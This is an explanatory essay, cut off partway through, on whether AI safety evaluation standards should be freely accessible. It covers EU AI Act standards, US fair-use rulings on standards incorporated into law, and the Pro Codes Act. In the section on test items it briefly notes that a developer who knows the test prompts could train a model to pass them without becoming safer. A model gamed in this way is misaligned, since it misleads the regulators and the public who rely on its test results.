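# Should AI safety evaluation standards be freely accessible to the public?

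## What AI safety evaluation standards are and who can read them

An AI safety evaluation standard is a document in which a standards body sets out how to test an AI system for harmful behaviour, failures or dangerous abilities, or how to manage and report such tests. The best-known standards body is ISO, in Geneva, and the European Union recognises three European ones, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Many standards bodies are private, hold copyright in their documents and earn part of their income by selling them. This mattered little to the general public when the buyers were mostly engineering firms, but it matters more now that laws on AI have begun to rely on these documents, above all the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

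A two-person company that sells software for sorting job applications might want to know what test its product has to pass, since the AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. The founders can read the Act free on the EU's website. They can also read Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the decision gave legal effect to the standard EN 18286:2026 on 14 October 2026. It was the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act.

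Decisions of this kind identify standards but don't reprint them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026), which deals with digital product passports, has an annex that lists six standards by number and title only. If the founders, or a journalist looking into hiring software, searched for EN 18286, they would find it for sale as a PDF on a reseller's page, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The free sample on that page comes from a draft.

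The Greek standards body offers a free draft on its website, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which is the version that went out for public comment ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February 2026 that this draft had not reached the required level of approval. CEN and CENELEC adopted a version in July. The draft's one-sentence description mentions the "improvement" of a quality management system, but the one in the announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), leaves that word out. The difference may not matter, but the founders would need the adopted text to find out, and they would be unwise to build a compliance file on the draft.

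### Text, method, items, results

People who argue about whether "the standard" should be open often mean different things by it: the text of the standard, the test method, the test items or the results. Suppose a standard for chatbots contained the sentence "The provider shall test whether the system gives instructions for causing serious physical harm, and shall fix an acceptable failure rate beforehand." That sentence is part of the standard's text. It creates a duty, and a reader can learn from it that a test must exist, but not much about what the test is like.

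The test method is the procedure for running and scoring the test, without the particular questions. For the chatbot, it might prescribe 300 prompts on topics such as poisons and explosives, two people to grade every reply, a third to settle disagreements, and a limit on how many harmful replies the developer may accept. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on details like the number of prompts. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to one such prompt in a hundred, its chance of passing 300 independent prompts without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 30 prompts, the chance is about 74%. "No failures found" is therefore decent evidence after 300 prompts but close to worthless after 30, and an outsider can only tell how many were used by reading the method.

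Test items are the prompts, tasks and answer keys that testers use. Here an item might be a question about a toxic gas, disguised as chemistry homework, with a note for graders on which details make a reply dangerous. The case for secrecy begins with these items, because a developer who has them can train a model to refuse the 300 prompts without changing how it responds to anything else. Even if nobody cheats, items on a public website can end up in the next model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The grading notes in this example are also a partial guide to doing harm. Testers therefore often keep a held-out test set, which is a set of items they don't show to any developer.

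Evaluators can report results as a certificate, a score (for example, four harmful replies in 300) or a full set of transcripts. Readers can learn every test item from the transcripts but almost nothing about the items from a score.

A publisher can therefore make the text and method of a standard public while keeping the test items private. Older product standards rarely needed this distinction because the method was the whole test. A toy standard may specify a flame, a distance and a number of seconds, and knowing these details does not help a flammable toy pass. But a language model can score much higher if its developer has seen the questions. An argument for free access to standards is thus not automatically an argument for free access to test items, and worries about leaked questions are a poor reason to charge for the text.

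"Free" can also refer to several arrangements, all less restrictive than a paid copy, which usually comes with a licence for one user. A library or reading room lets people consult a copy without paying, if they can get there. Read-only access lets people view the text on a website without paying, but not download, print or reuse it. Free download lets readers keep a copy, although the publisher normally retains the copyright. Free reuse is the least restrictive and lets anyone translate the text, annotate it, or build its clauses into software.

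Different readers need different levels of access. The two founders could probably manage with read-only access and their own notes. A volunteer who wants to publish an open-source compliance checker that shows the wording of each clause next to the relevant code needs reuse rights, so a free download under full copyright might not be enough.

### Who writes AI standards, and on what terms

Six organisations publish most of the documents discussed in this debate. Companies and lawmakers use NIST and MLCommons documents in much the same way as ISO standards, although neither organisation is a standards body in the sense that ISO is.

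| Organisation | What it is | An AI document | Terms for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI subcommittee of the two main global standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on AI management systems | Paid, with a free preview |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | AI committee of two European standards bodies | EN 18286:2026, on quality management | Paid, through national bodies and resellers |
| ETSI | European standards body for telecommunications and related fields | EN 304 223, on baseline cybersecurity for AI | Free download |
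| IEEE | International association of engineers | IEEE 7000-2021, on ethical concerns in system design | Mostly paid; some AI ethics standards free on registration |
| NIST | US government agency for measurement and standards | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Free download; free reuse in the United States |
| MLCommons | Consortium of companies and researchers | AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots | Free method; part of the prompts withheld |

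ETSI has the same official status in Europe as CEN and CENELEC, but it publishes its standards for free. EU recognition therefore does not depend on charging for standards.

The standards for the AI Act are drafted by JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and do not draft. Agreements between the European and international standards bodies let JTC 21 adopt an ISO standard whole, so a text in which ISO holds copyright can acquire legal effect in Europe. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, called on the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency around this drafting work. Her request concerns how the standards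 are developed, which is separate from whether the finished texts are free to read, since a committee could publish all its minutes and still sell the standard.

AI standards on the same subject can have very different terms of access. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both came out in 2023, and both cover how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems. NIST divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage). It publishes the framework, which taxpayers have already paid for, on its website and lets anyone copy it, since US law gives no domestic copyright to works of federal employees. ISO and IEC sell their standard, which, unlike NIST's framework, lists requirements against which an outside auditor can certify a company. A firm whose customers demand a certificate therefore cannot use NIST's framework instead.

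Both documents tell a company to measure its systems, but neither supplies the test itself, such as a set of prompts and a pass mark. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. A company that bought ISO/IEC 42001 to prepare for the Act now has a second document to buy.

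### How a law comes to depend on a standard

A paid standard that nobody has to follow is an ordinary product, like a textbook. Its price becomes a public matter once a law attaches consequences to the standard, which lawmakers can do in three main ways.

Incorporation by reference is the most direct way to make a standard binding: a law or rule names an outside document without reprinting it. American regulators do this routinely. The federal safety rule for toys, for example, incorporates ASTM F963, a standard from the private body ASTM, so a manufacturer who ignores it breaks the law. Because the legal duty is then set out in a private document, American courts have had to rule on whether posting such documents online is fair use, the US copyright exception that allows some copying without permission.

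The EU mostly works through a presumption of conformity. The Commission asks the European bodies for a harmonised standard, meaning one written to support a particular EU law. If it approves the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal. Companies that rely on the standard are from then on "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation, as the Commission told the Ombudsman. Using the standard is voluntary, so the founders may prove in some other way that their software meets the Act. But they would give up a large advantage, because under the presumption the authorities have to disprove conformity. In 2024 the EU's highest court had to decide what this legal effect means for public access to harmonised standards.

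A standard confers the presumption of conformity only once it has been cited. Adam Leon Smith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", and adoption alone would confer no presumption. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 but conferred no presumption until it was cited about three months later, on 14 October. Even then, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the cited standards cover, a rule in Article 40 of the Act that the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* restates. A company that follows a cited standard for quality management therefore gets no presumption from it that its software is accurate or unbiased.

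The remaining, less strict route is for a law to name a standard as good practice, or to make following it part of a company's legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, listed both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

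Charging for a standard does more harm under some of these arrangements than others. A company in Colorado's position could pick the free document and lose little. The founders in Europe have a legal alternative to EN 18286, but it is expensive and uncertain because they would have to build their own case for compliance, which is harder for a small firm than a large one. Under incorporation by reference, there is no alternative. The case for free access is therefore strongest where the law leaves the reader no other document to use, and European harmonised standards are much closer to that situation than their voluntary label suggests.

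### How much testing the AI Act standards contain

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Accuracy and robustness are the obvious areas for tests, while quality management, the first area to get through the process, is among the least likely to include them.

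Quality management standards govern how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible, which documents it keeps, and how it handles complaints and changes. The October 2025 draft of one such standard, EN 18286, also covers testing, in clause 8.4 on verification and validation. Under that clause the provider, the Act's word for the company that puts an AI system on the market, must write its own test plans and procedures to suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. These must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and set out the test conditions so that someone else could reproduce them. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on sale, and decides for itself how often to repeat it.

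The clause itself does not specify how many test cases to run, which measure to use or what score is good enough. CEN-CENELEC refers readers to another draft, prEN 18229-2, for accuracy testing and to prEN 18228 for risk management. The annexes do not supply these details either. They cover consultation on fundamental rights and the document's relationship to the Act and to other standards. The adopted version may be more specific, but it could hardly set one pass mark for every kind of provider it covers, from makers of medical devices to sellers of hiring software.

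So after paying for the standard to find out what test their product must pass, the founders would learn that they have to write the test themselves. The text would still be useful to them, because it sets out what a test plan must contain and what evidence to keep, and an inspector will judge them on both.

The standards still in draft contain more test content. For hiring software, the most relevant is prEN 18283, on bias. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, dates the project's start to November 2024, and the draft opened for public comment only in October 2026. The draft's stated scope, in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which suggests that providers and deployers choose which bias counts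 as unwanted.

Beatrice Napolitano describes those choices in an opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026). Under the draft, a provider must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. It must record all this in a "bias profile". The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of how the system affects people in the real world.

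Whether a tool passes can depend on which measure of fairness the provider chooses. Napolitano imagines 100 job applicants in blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 in red shoes, 20 of them qualified. A tool that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, and recommends nobody else, recommends 40 blue-shoed and 16 red-shoed applicants. It passes a test of equal opportunity, which compares the shares of qualified people found, but fails a test of demographic parity, which compares the shares of each group recommended (40% against 16%). If the tool instead recommends 30 from each group, it passes demographic parity but fails equal opportunity. Even if it picks qualified people first, it finds only 30 of the 50 qualified blue-shoed applicants (60%) but all 20 of the qualified red-shoed ones (100%). The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once, and it leaves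 the choice of measure to the provider.

If prEN 18283 were free to read, the journalist could explain which measures a company may choose from and which steps it may not skip. Free access would not reveal which measure a given company chose or how its software scored, because according to Napolitano the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own products, with no outside audit before release.

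Two other documents contain methods that an outsider might want to read. The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines ways of measuring whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. ISO and IEC's 2021 technical report on bias, TR 24027, covers measurement techniques and methods for assessing bias at every stage of a system's life, according to the British catalogue entry, BSI's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*. The report itself, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), carries an "All rights reserved" notice, which here restricts a test method and not merely a management procedure. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that any of the documents contains secret test items, so the usual argument for hiding AI tests does not support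 restricting them.

The founders have some time before the Act takes full effect, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, says will happen in 2028. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals mention the delay in standards. In the meantime, the founders will accumulate drafts and purchases, since each further standard is a separate document with its own price.

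None of this work covers the case of the chatbot and the dangerous instructions. The harmonised standards now in preparation deal with high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. For general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, the Commission has instead endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which confers no presumption of conformity. A reader who wants to see a set of dangerous prompts with a scoring rule has to look outside the AI Act's standards, to testing programmes such as AILuminate.

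## What United States courts have ruled on standards written into law

The leading American cases on paid standards concern building codes, electrical codes and steel pipe, not AI. They raise a simpler form of the two founders' problem, in which a government makes people obey a document that a private body charges them to read. Since 2002 the courts have mostly sided with people who post such documents for free, but the courts' reasons have changed, and the most recent ruling is provisional.

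### What "reasonably available" means

A federal agency generally can't enforce a rule that it hasn't published in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules. Under a provision Congress passed in 1966, now 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), an outside document counts as published if the agency incorporates it by reference, the Director of the Federal Register approves, and the document is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The regulations in 1 CFR Part 51 set out how an agency gets that approval.

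In 1966, the government could do little more to make a technical document available than keep one copy in a Washington reading room while the publisher sold others by post. In 2012 Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia University, and others petitioned the Office of the Federal Register to update the test so that "reasonably available" would mean free to read online. The Office declined in a final rule of November 2014, arguing that Congress had not given it the power to impose such a condition. It also feared that if standards bodies refused to give their texts away, agencies would have to write their own, even though a 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, tells agencies to use privately developed standards where they can. The Office instead requires agencies to summarise an incorporated document when they publish the rule, and to tell readers how to get it.

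Under federal law, then, a standard can count as available even if people must pay for it, and the Office set no price above which it would count as unavailable. The Office's rule also binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Philadelphia's building code or any state law on AI. People who wanted free access turned to copyright law instead.

### From the public domain to fair use

Two small towns in north Texas, Anna and Savoy, adopted a model building code from a private body, the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI). Peter Veeck, who ran a website about the region, bought the code on disk for $72 and posted it as the law of the two towns. In *Veeck v. SBCCI* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in his favour. The majority held that nobody can own the law, so the model code entered the public domain as the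 law of Anna and Savoy once the towns enacted it. The majority also reasoned that copyright protects the way an idea is expressed but not the idea itself. Because the only way to state Savoy's building law exactly is to repeat its words, those words lose protection.

The majority also limited its ruling in a way that matters for AI standards. SBCCI had written its code to be enacted and had encouraged towns to enact it. The judges distinguished this from a law merely referring to an outside standard, and they did not disturb earlier rulings on such references. In one of those rulings, from 1997, the Ninth Circuit let the American Medical Association keep the copyright in its list of medical procedure codes, although a federal agency required doctors to use the list when billing.

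The Supreme Court ruled on a closely related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), holding by five votes to four that Georgia could not claim copyright in the annotations to its official code. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, had posted the annotated code. Anyone could read the statutes for free, but the annotations, which include summaries of court rulings, came in a paid edition that the publisher LexisNexis prepared for a commission of the state legislature. Chief Justice Roberts observed that someone reading the free version would see statutes without learning that Georgia's supreme court had held parts of them unconstitutional.

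The Supreme Court based its decision in *Georgia* on authorship, holding that judges and legislators cannot own what they write as part of their official duties, whether or not the text has the force of law. The legal technology site LawNext points out that this does not directly settle the position of a private body such as ASTM. The decision also arguably weakens *Veeck*, because the Fifth Circuit had focused on whether a text was law rather than on who wrote it. ISO's committees have no power to legislate in any country, so *Georgia* is little help to someone who posts an ISO standard.

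ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org in Washington, D.C., for posting hundreds of their standards. The trial court ordered the nonprofit to stop. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision and asked for a fuller record on fair use, without deciding whether standards lose their copyright when they are incorporated into law. Restrepo (2026) reports in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* that the trial court then found fair use for 184 standards that laws directly incorporated, and that the appeals court affirmed this in 2023. The trial court had rejected the defence for 32 other standards, for which it did not find that the posted text had become law.

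The change of argument matters in practice because fair use leaves the standards body with its copyright, whereas *Veeck* puts an enacted text in the public domain. A fair use ruling excuses only one copier for one use, so the body can still sell and license the standard and sue over other uses. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

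In judging purpose, the D.C. Circuit gave decisive weight to the fact that the standards bodies publish good engineering practice, whereas Public.Resource.Org publishes "only what the law is", including versions that the standards bodies had since replaced. The judges also found the evidence of financial harm weak, because the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis of it after years of free posting, and ASTM's sales had grown in the meantime. The standards bodies offered free reading rooms on their own websites, but the court noted that people could not search, print or download the text there.

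### The four factors in the UpCodes case

ASTM's case against UpCodes tested whether the reasoning applied to Public.Resource.Org, a charity, also covers a business. UpCodes, a for-profit startup founded in 2016, runs a searchable library of building codes. In April 2024 it began posting ASTM standards without a licence, including ten on steel and aluminium for construction. Philadelphia has adopted the 2018 International Building Code, a private model code that names these ten standards, though no city ordinance names them directly. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case was pending. The trial judge refused in October 2024, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the refusal.

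The court followed the D.C. Circuit on the purpose of the copying and found it "transformative", meaning that it served a different end from the original. ASTM objected that UpCodes had not changed a word. Judge Restrepo, who wrote the opinion, replied that a copy can have a new purpose without new wording, and pointed to how UpCodes works. It posts a standard only if a law has incorporated it, and it keeps the incorporated version even when ASTM has issued a newer one, as ASTM had for nine of the ten standards. Users have to pick a jurisdiction before they see the text, and the site shows any local amendments.

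Courts judging the purpose of a use also consider whether it is commercial. Anyone with a free account can read and copy the standards on UpCodes, while paying customers get bookmarks, annotation and AI tools. The trial judge called UpCodes's use largely noncommercial. The Third Circuit was more sceptical. It thought UpCodes surely gained something from the extra visitors, but it had no good evidence of how much, and it concluded that the commercial question helped neither side much.

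The judges found the nature of the work easier to assess. Copyright protects novels more strongly than factual writing, and a specification for steel pipe is highly factual. The judges thought that incorporation into law had moved the standards even further from what copyright mainly exists to protect. It did not matter to them that the law had incorporated the standards indirectly, through a model code.

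UpCodes had copied all ten standards in full, which normally counts against fair use. But the International Building Code requires steel pipe piles to conform to the material requirements in the standard ASTM A252 without saying which clauses those are, so a builder has to read the whole document to find them. The court allowed UpCodes to copy even the appendices that ASTM labels non-mandatory. A252, for example, lets a pipe wall be up to 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, and a table in an appendix lists the resulting minimums. This is not the most convincing example, since readers can calculate the minimums themselves (0.4375 inches for a half-inch wall), but people do use notes and tables to work out what a rule requires of them.

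The effect on the market was the only factor that did not favour UpCodes. The appeals court accepted the trial judge's finding that the free copies were effective substitutes for ASTM's, then looked for evidence that ASTM was losing much money. ASTM showed that a modest number of people who opened the standards on UpCodes were known ASTM subscribers or shared an email domain with one, but not that any of them had cancelled. ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but the court could not tell how much of that came from standards written into law. UpCodes had evidence that PDF sales of the ten standards dropped considerably once ASTM updated them. If most incorporated standards are out of date, free copies may do little harm to sales of current ones.

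The court weighed this uncertain loss against the public benefit, which it thought clear and significant for builders, residents, inspectors and reporters. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' brief, *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2025), had argued that journalists must be able to republish incorporated standards as well as read them. ASTM replied that it gives a free copy to anyone who can't afford one. The judges found the procedure for requesting one opaque, and saw no evidence that anyone had used it to get these ten standards. But they also accepted that a large enough loss could leave ASTM unable to write standards at all, which would hurt the public too, and they called this factor "equivocal".

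The opinion is weakest on market harm. Fair use is a defence, so UpCodes had the burden of proving it, and the Supreme Court has warned that a defendant will have difficulty doing so without favourable evidence about the market. Neither side offered much evidence here, but the court did not hold that against UpCodes. ASTM presumably knows how many of its subscribers have cancelled and what share of its income comes from standards incorporated into law. If those figures show harm, it can present them at trial.

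When a court rules on a preliminary injunction, it predicts who will probably win, based on a partial record. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* therefore lists the outcome as a preliminary finding of fair use, and the trial court still has to decide whether the defence succeeds. ASTM sells a subscription package of more than 2,300 standards named in building codes, which sounds much like what UpCodes offers. One open question is whether the package includes the outdated versions and arranges them by building code. If it does, UpCodes' purpose will look much less distinctive. The Third Circuit declined to consider UpCodes' other arguments because fair use was enough to decide the appeal, so it did not rule on whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

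### The case for the standards bodies

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners including standards bodies, disputes the ruling's central reasoning. Its *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, in which the justices told courts to consider what a copier does with a work, not what the copier meant by it. The Alliance argues that the Third Circuit mistook UpCodes' mission statement for its purpose. Any company can describe its mission in terms of the public interest. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, made an argument similar to UpCodes' for lending scanned books for free, and lost in 2024.

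The complaint about the mission statement is only partly right. The court quotes the statement but relies more on what the website does, such as showing superseded versions under the law that adopted them. If UpCodes posted ASTM's newest editions regardless of whether any city had adopted them, most of this reasoning would not apply. Two weeks after the ruling, the Alliance's chief executive went further, inaccurately telling a House subcommittee that the only difference the court found between the two publishers was that one charges and the other doesn't (Kupferschmid, 2026, *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid*).

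The Alliance's argument about the readers is stronger. The court admitted that both publishers serve architects, engineers and builders who want to comply with the rules. A contractor in Philadelphia who needs A252 will use it for the same purpose whether she buys it from ASTM or opens it on UpCodes, and she is the kind of customer ASTM could lose. The Alliance also denies that old and new standards have separate markets, comparing them to films, which still sell a year or two after release. However, it grants that the market for older works may be smaller, and the court could not determine the size of that market.

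A September 2026 ruling from the same court suggests that its tolerance of copying has limits. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, rejected fair use for Ross, which had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to train an AI research tool. Ross's purpose was highly similar to the publisher's, and it hoped to compete directly with the publisher. At the hearing, Ross had relied on the UpCodes decision. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, written before the ruling, warned that this could backfire because, in its reading, UpCodes won only after ASTM failed to prove that the free copies had taken over its market.

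Standards bodies also have a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and copyright is a kind of property. If a city council could end a copyright by adopting a standard, it would be taking property without paying for it. In a 1994 case about a guide to used-car prices, which some states used in their rules on insurance payments, the Second Circuit warned that ending the copyright would raise very substantial problems under this clause. The argument is strongest for a body that never asked for its standard to become law, and weaker for SBCCI, which promoted its code to local governments.

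Fair use avoids much of the takings problem, because the owner keeps the copyright, which never included a right to forbid fair copying. A standards body might answer that the copying became fair only because the government adopted the text, so the government still caused the loss. The courts that ruled on fair use did not need to settle this. Even if the argument succeeded, the remedy for a taking is compensation, which would be a reason for governments to pay standards bodies but not much of a reason to charge readers.

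### The Pro Codes Act

The Pro Codes Act, a bill before Congress, would largely remove this question from the courts. A standard would keep its copyright after becoming law, provided that the standards body let everyone read the incorporated parts free online. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the House version would preserve copyright only if the body posts the standard within a reasonable time after learning that a law has cited it. The body could require readers to create a free account. Anyone claiming that the body had broken the rules would have to prove it.

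The bill would provide read-only access, so the volunteer with the compliance checker would gain nothing from it and might have a weaker defence in court. UpCodes' best argument was that it could not show people the law without copying it. A judge might find that argument much less persuasive once an official free copy existed, even if the bill did not change the fair use defence itself.

Standards bodies disagree about the bill. ASHRAE, which writes heating and ventilation standards and was a plaintiff against Public.Resource.Org, supports it, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2026), the bill's lead Senate sponsor. ASME (2026), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, told the House subcommittee in April that the bill would force nonprofits to give away copyrighted work. Kupferschmid supported the bill at the same hearing, arguing that it would protect the income that pays for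 new standards and that courts deciding one case at a time could not produce a uniform rule. In a footnote, he added that AI models trained on outdated standards found online could give dangerous answers. That is a fair worry, but an outdated edition is sometimes still legally binding, and a model trained only on the newest text would then also mislead people.

Kupferschmid had one reservation about the bill, which would let a standards body keep its copyright only if it posts the text online. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make protection of foreign works depend on formalities such as registration, and the posting requirement might count as one. Congress could avoid this problem by applying the rule only to American owners, but ISO and IEC are both based in Geneva. The bill would then make ASTM's pipe standards free to read, while ISO/IEC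 42001, a standard for managing AI, would stay on sale. Kupferschmid prefers to keep the copyright intact and stop owners from enforcing it until the text is online.

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. An earlier version fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed in a House vote in July 2024. The current House bill, H.R. 4072, dates from June 2025, and the Senate bill, S. 4145 (U.S. Senate, *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026*, 2026), dates from 19 March 2026. The tracking site PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* still listed the Senate bill as in committee at the start of September, and its *Pro Codes Act* page listed the House bill at the same stage in June. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

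### Posting ISO/IEC 42001

State AI laws tend to refer to standards more loosely than building codes do. The Texas law described earlier names only one document, which is free. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not specify which standards to use. Of the three laws, only Colorado's 2024 law names a standard that is not free, ISO/IEC 42001.

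As first passed, the Colorado law used the standard in two ways. It required a business that uses high-risk AI, for instance to screen job applicants, to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. It also gave a company a defence against the state's attorney general if the company found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. In 2025 the legislature delayed the start date from February to June 2026, and it can remove the standard's name at any time. The 2024 wording is still the best test of how far the court rulings reach.

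Suppose a volunteer in Denver posts all of ISO/IEC 42001 under the heading "Colorado AI law", because the state's AI statute names the standard in a defence it provides. ISO sues, and the volunteer pleads fair use.

The volunteer has a respectable argument. A company can't tell whether it qualifies for the defence without reading the standard, and a judge deciding the point would have to read it too, so the text can determine who wins a case. ISO would reply that the text imposes no duty on anyone, because a company can obey the statute without using the defence, or use NIST's framework instead of ISO's. Restrepo seems to have had such cases in mind when writing, in a footnote to the UpCodes opinion, that the ruling does not cover a standard that a code has "merely referenced". How much a copier may post depends on how much of the standard the law has made binding. If none of it is binding,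 the volunteer is giving away a management handbook that ISO sells, rather than publishing the law.

Her argument on market effect is weaker than UpCodes' was. Nine of the ten ASTM standards were out of date and selling poorly, whereas companies still buy ISO/IEC 42001 to get certified. Her copy would compete with a current product in Colorado and elsewhere. The factual nature of the work would still favour her, but the other fair use factors would probably go against her, and she would probably lose.

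The result would probably be different if the statute said "A business that uses AI in hiring shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001". The standard would then be in the same position as A252, because businesses would break the law by ignoring it and would need all of it to know what to do. ISO's loss would be at least as large, but so would the public benefit, and the volunteer would now be copying the standard to show people their legal duties. A court that followed the UpCodes reasoning would probably protect her. She could not count on that, because Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, where judges may find the rulings from Philadelphia and Washington persuasive but don't have to follow them.

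Colorado's rule on risk management programmes falls between these two. The statute itself requires every business it covers to have a programme, and the standard is one of several measures for judging whether that programme is good enough. None of the rulings directly addresses a text that has this much influence but no binding force. The EU's harmonised standards are in a similar position.

All these rulings concern the published text of a standard. Fair use excuses a person who copies a document she already has but gives her no right to demand one, so the UpCodes decision does not force an organisation to release a held-out test set. But if a standards body printed 300 test prompts in an annex to a standard, and a law then required compliance with the whole document, the reasoning about A252's appendices would help anyone who wanted to repost the prompts. Keeping the prompts in a separate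 file that no law names would avoid this risk.

A federal agency would struggle to incorporate a secret test into its rules by reference, because test items that developers are not allowed to see are hardly "reasonably available" to the people they affect, at any price. The agency could instead incorporate the test method and let the testers choose the prompts.

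## What the European courts have ruled on standards that support EU law

The leading European cases are about people who want the authorities to give them a copy of a standard, whereas the American cases were about people who already had a copy and wanted to post it. The European Commission receives the text of a harmonised standard before deciding whether to cite it, and a 2001 EU law lets people request documents the Commission holds. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union built on an earlier ruling about crushed stone and held that the Commission had been wrong to refuse such a request on the ground that CEN owned the copyright.

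### The stone under a Dublin youth centre

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a layer of crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and Elliott spent €1.5 million on repairs. In 2011 an Irish court found that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell and crack concrete, and that its sulphur content did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard. Irish Asphalt appealed. National judges can refer questions to the Court of Justice only about EU law, so Ireland's Supreme Court had to ask whether a document from CEN, a private association, counted as EU law.

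In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal (paragraph 40), because the standard determines which products get the presumption of conformity. Stone that meets EN 13242, for example, gets the presumption, and companies can then sell it throughout the EU without any member state adding requirements of its own. A judge has to consult the standard to know whether a particular load of stone qualifies.

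The Court reached this conclusion even though a supplier could prove by other means that its stone was fit for use, and even though a private body had written the standard. It held that allowing other proof did not remove the standard's legal effects. On the standard's private authorship, the Court stressed how much control the Commission kept. The Commission's 1998 request to CEN had set out which characteristics of the stone to cover, and had required progress reports and a look at the final drafts. Above all, the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published a reference to it.

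EN 13242's status as part of EU law had modest consequences for Elliott's case. The Court ruled that the standard did not bind Irish judges on how to prove a breach of contract, because the directive behind it governed market access, not disputes between buyers and sellers. The Court also had no reason to discuss whether people should be able to read the standard for free. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* therefore treats the phrase "part of EU law" as a point about the Court's jurisdiction only. That reading was reasonable in 2016, because the Irish judges had asked about jurisdiction and the Court had long been willing to interpret non-binding EU measures, but it is very hard to defend after 2024.

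### The request for four standards

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, the American nonprofit from the fair use cases, and the Irish nonprofit Right to Know asked the Commission for four CEN standards. Three were toy standards that covered chemistry sets, other chemical toys, and nitrosamines, which can cause cancer and are found in some rubber. The fourth described how to simulate wear on coated objects before testing how much nickel they release.

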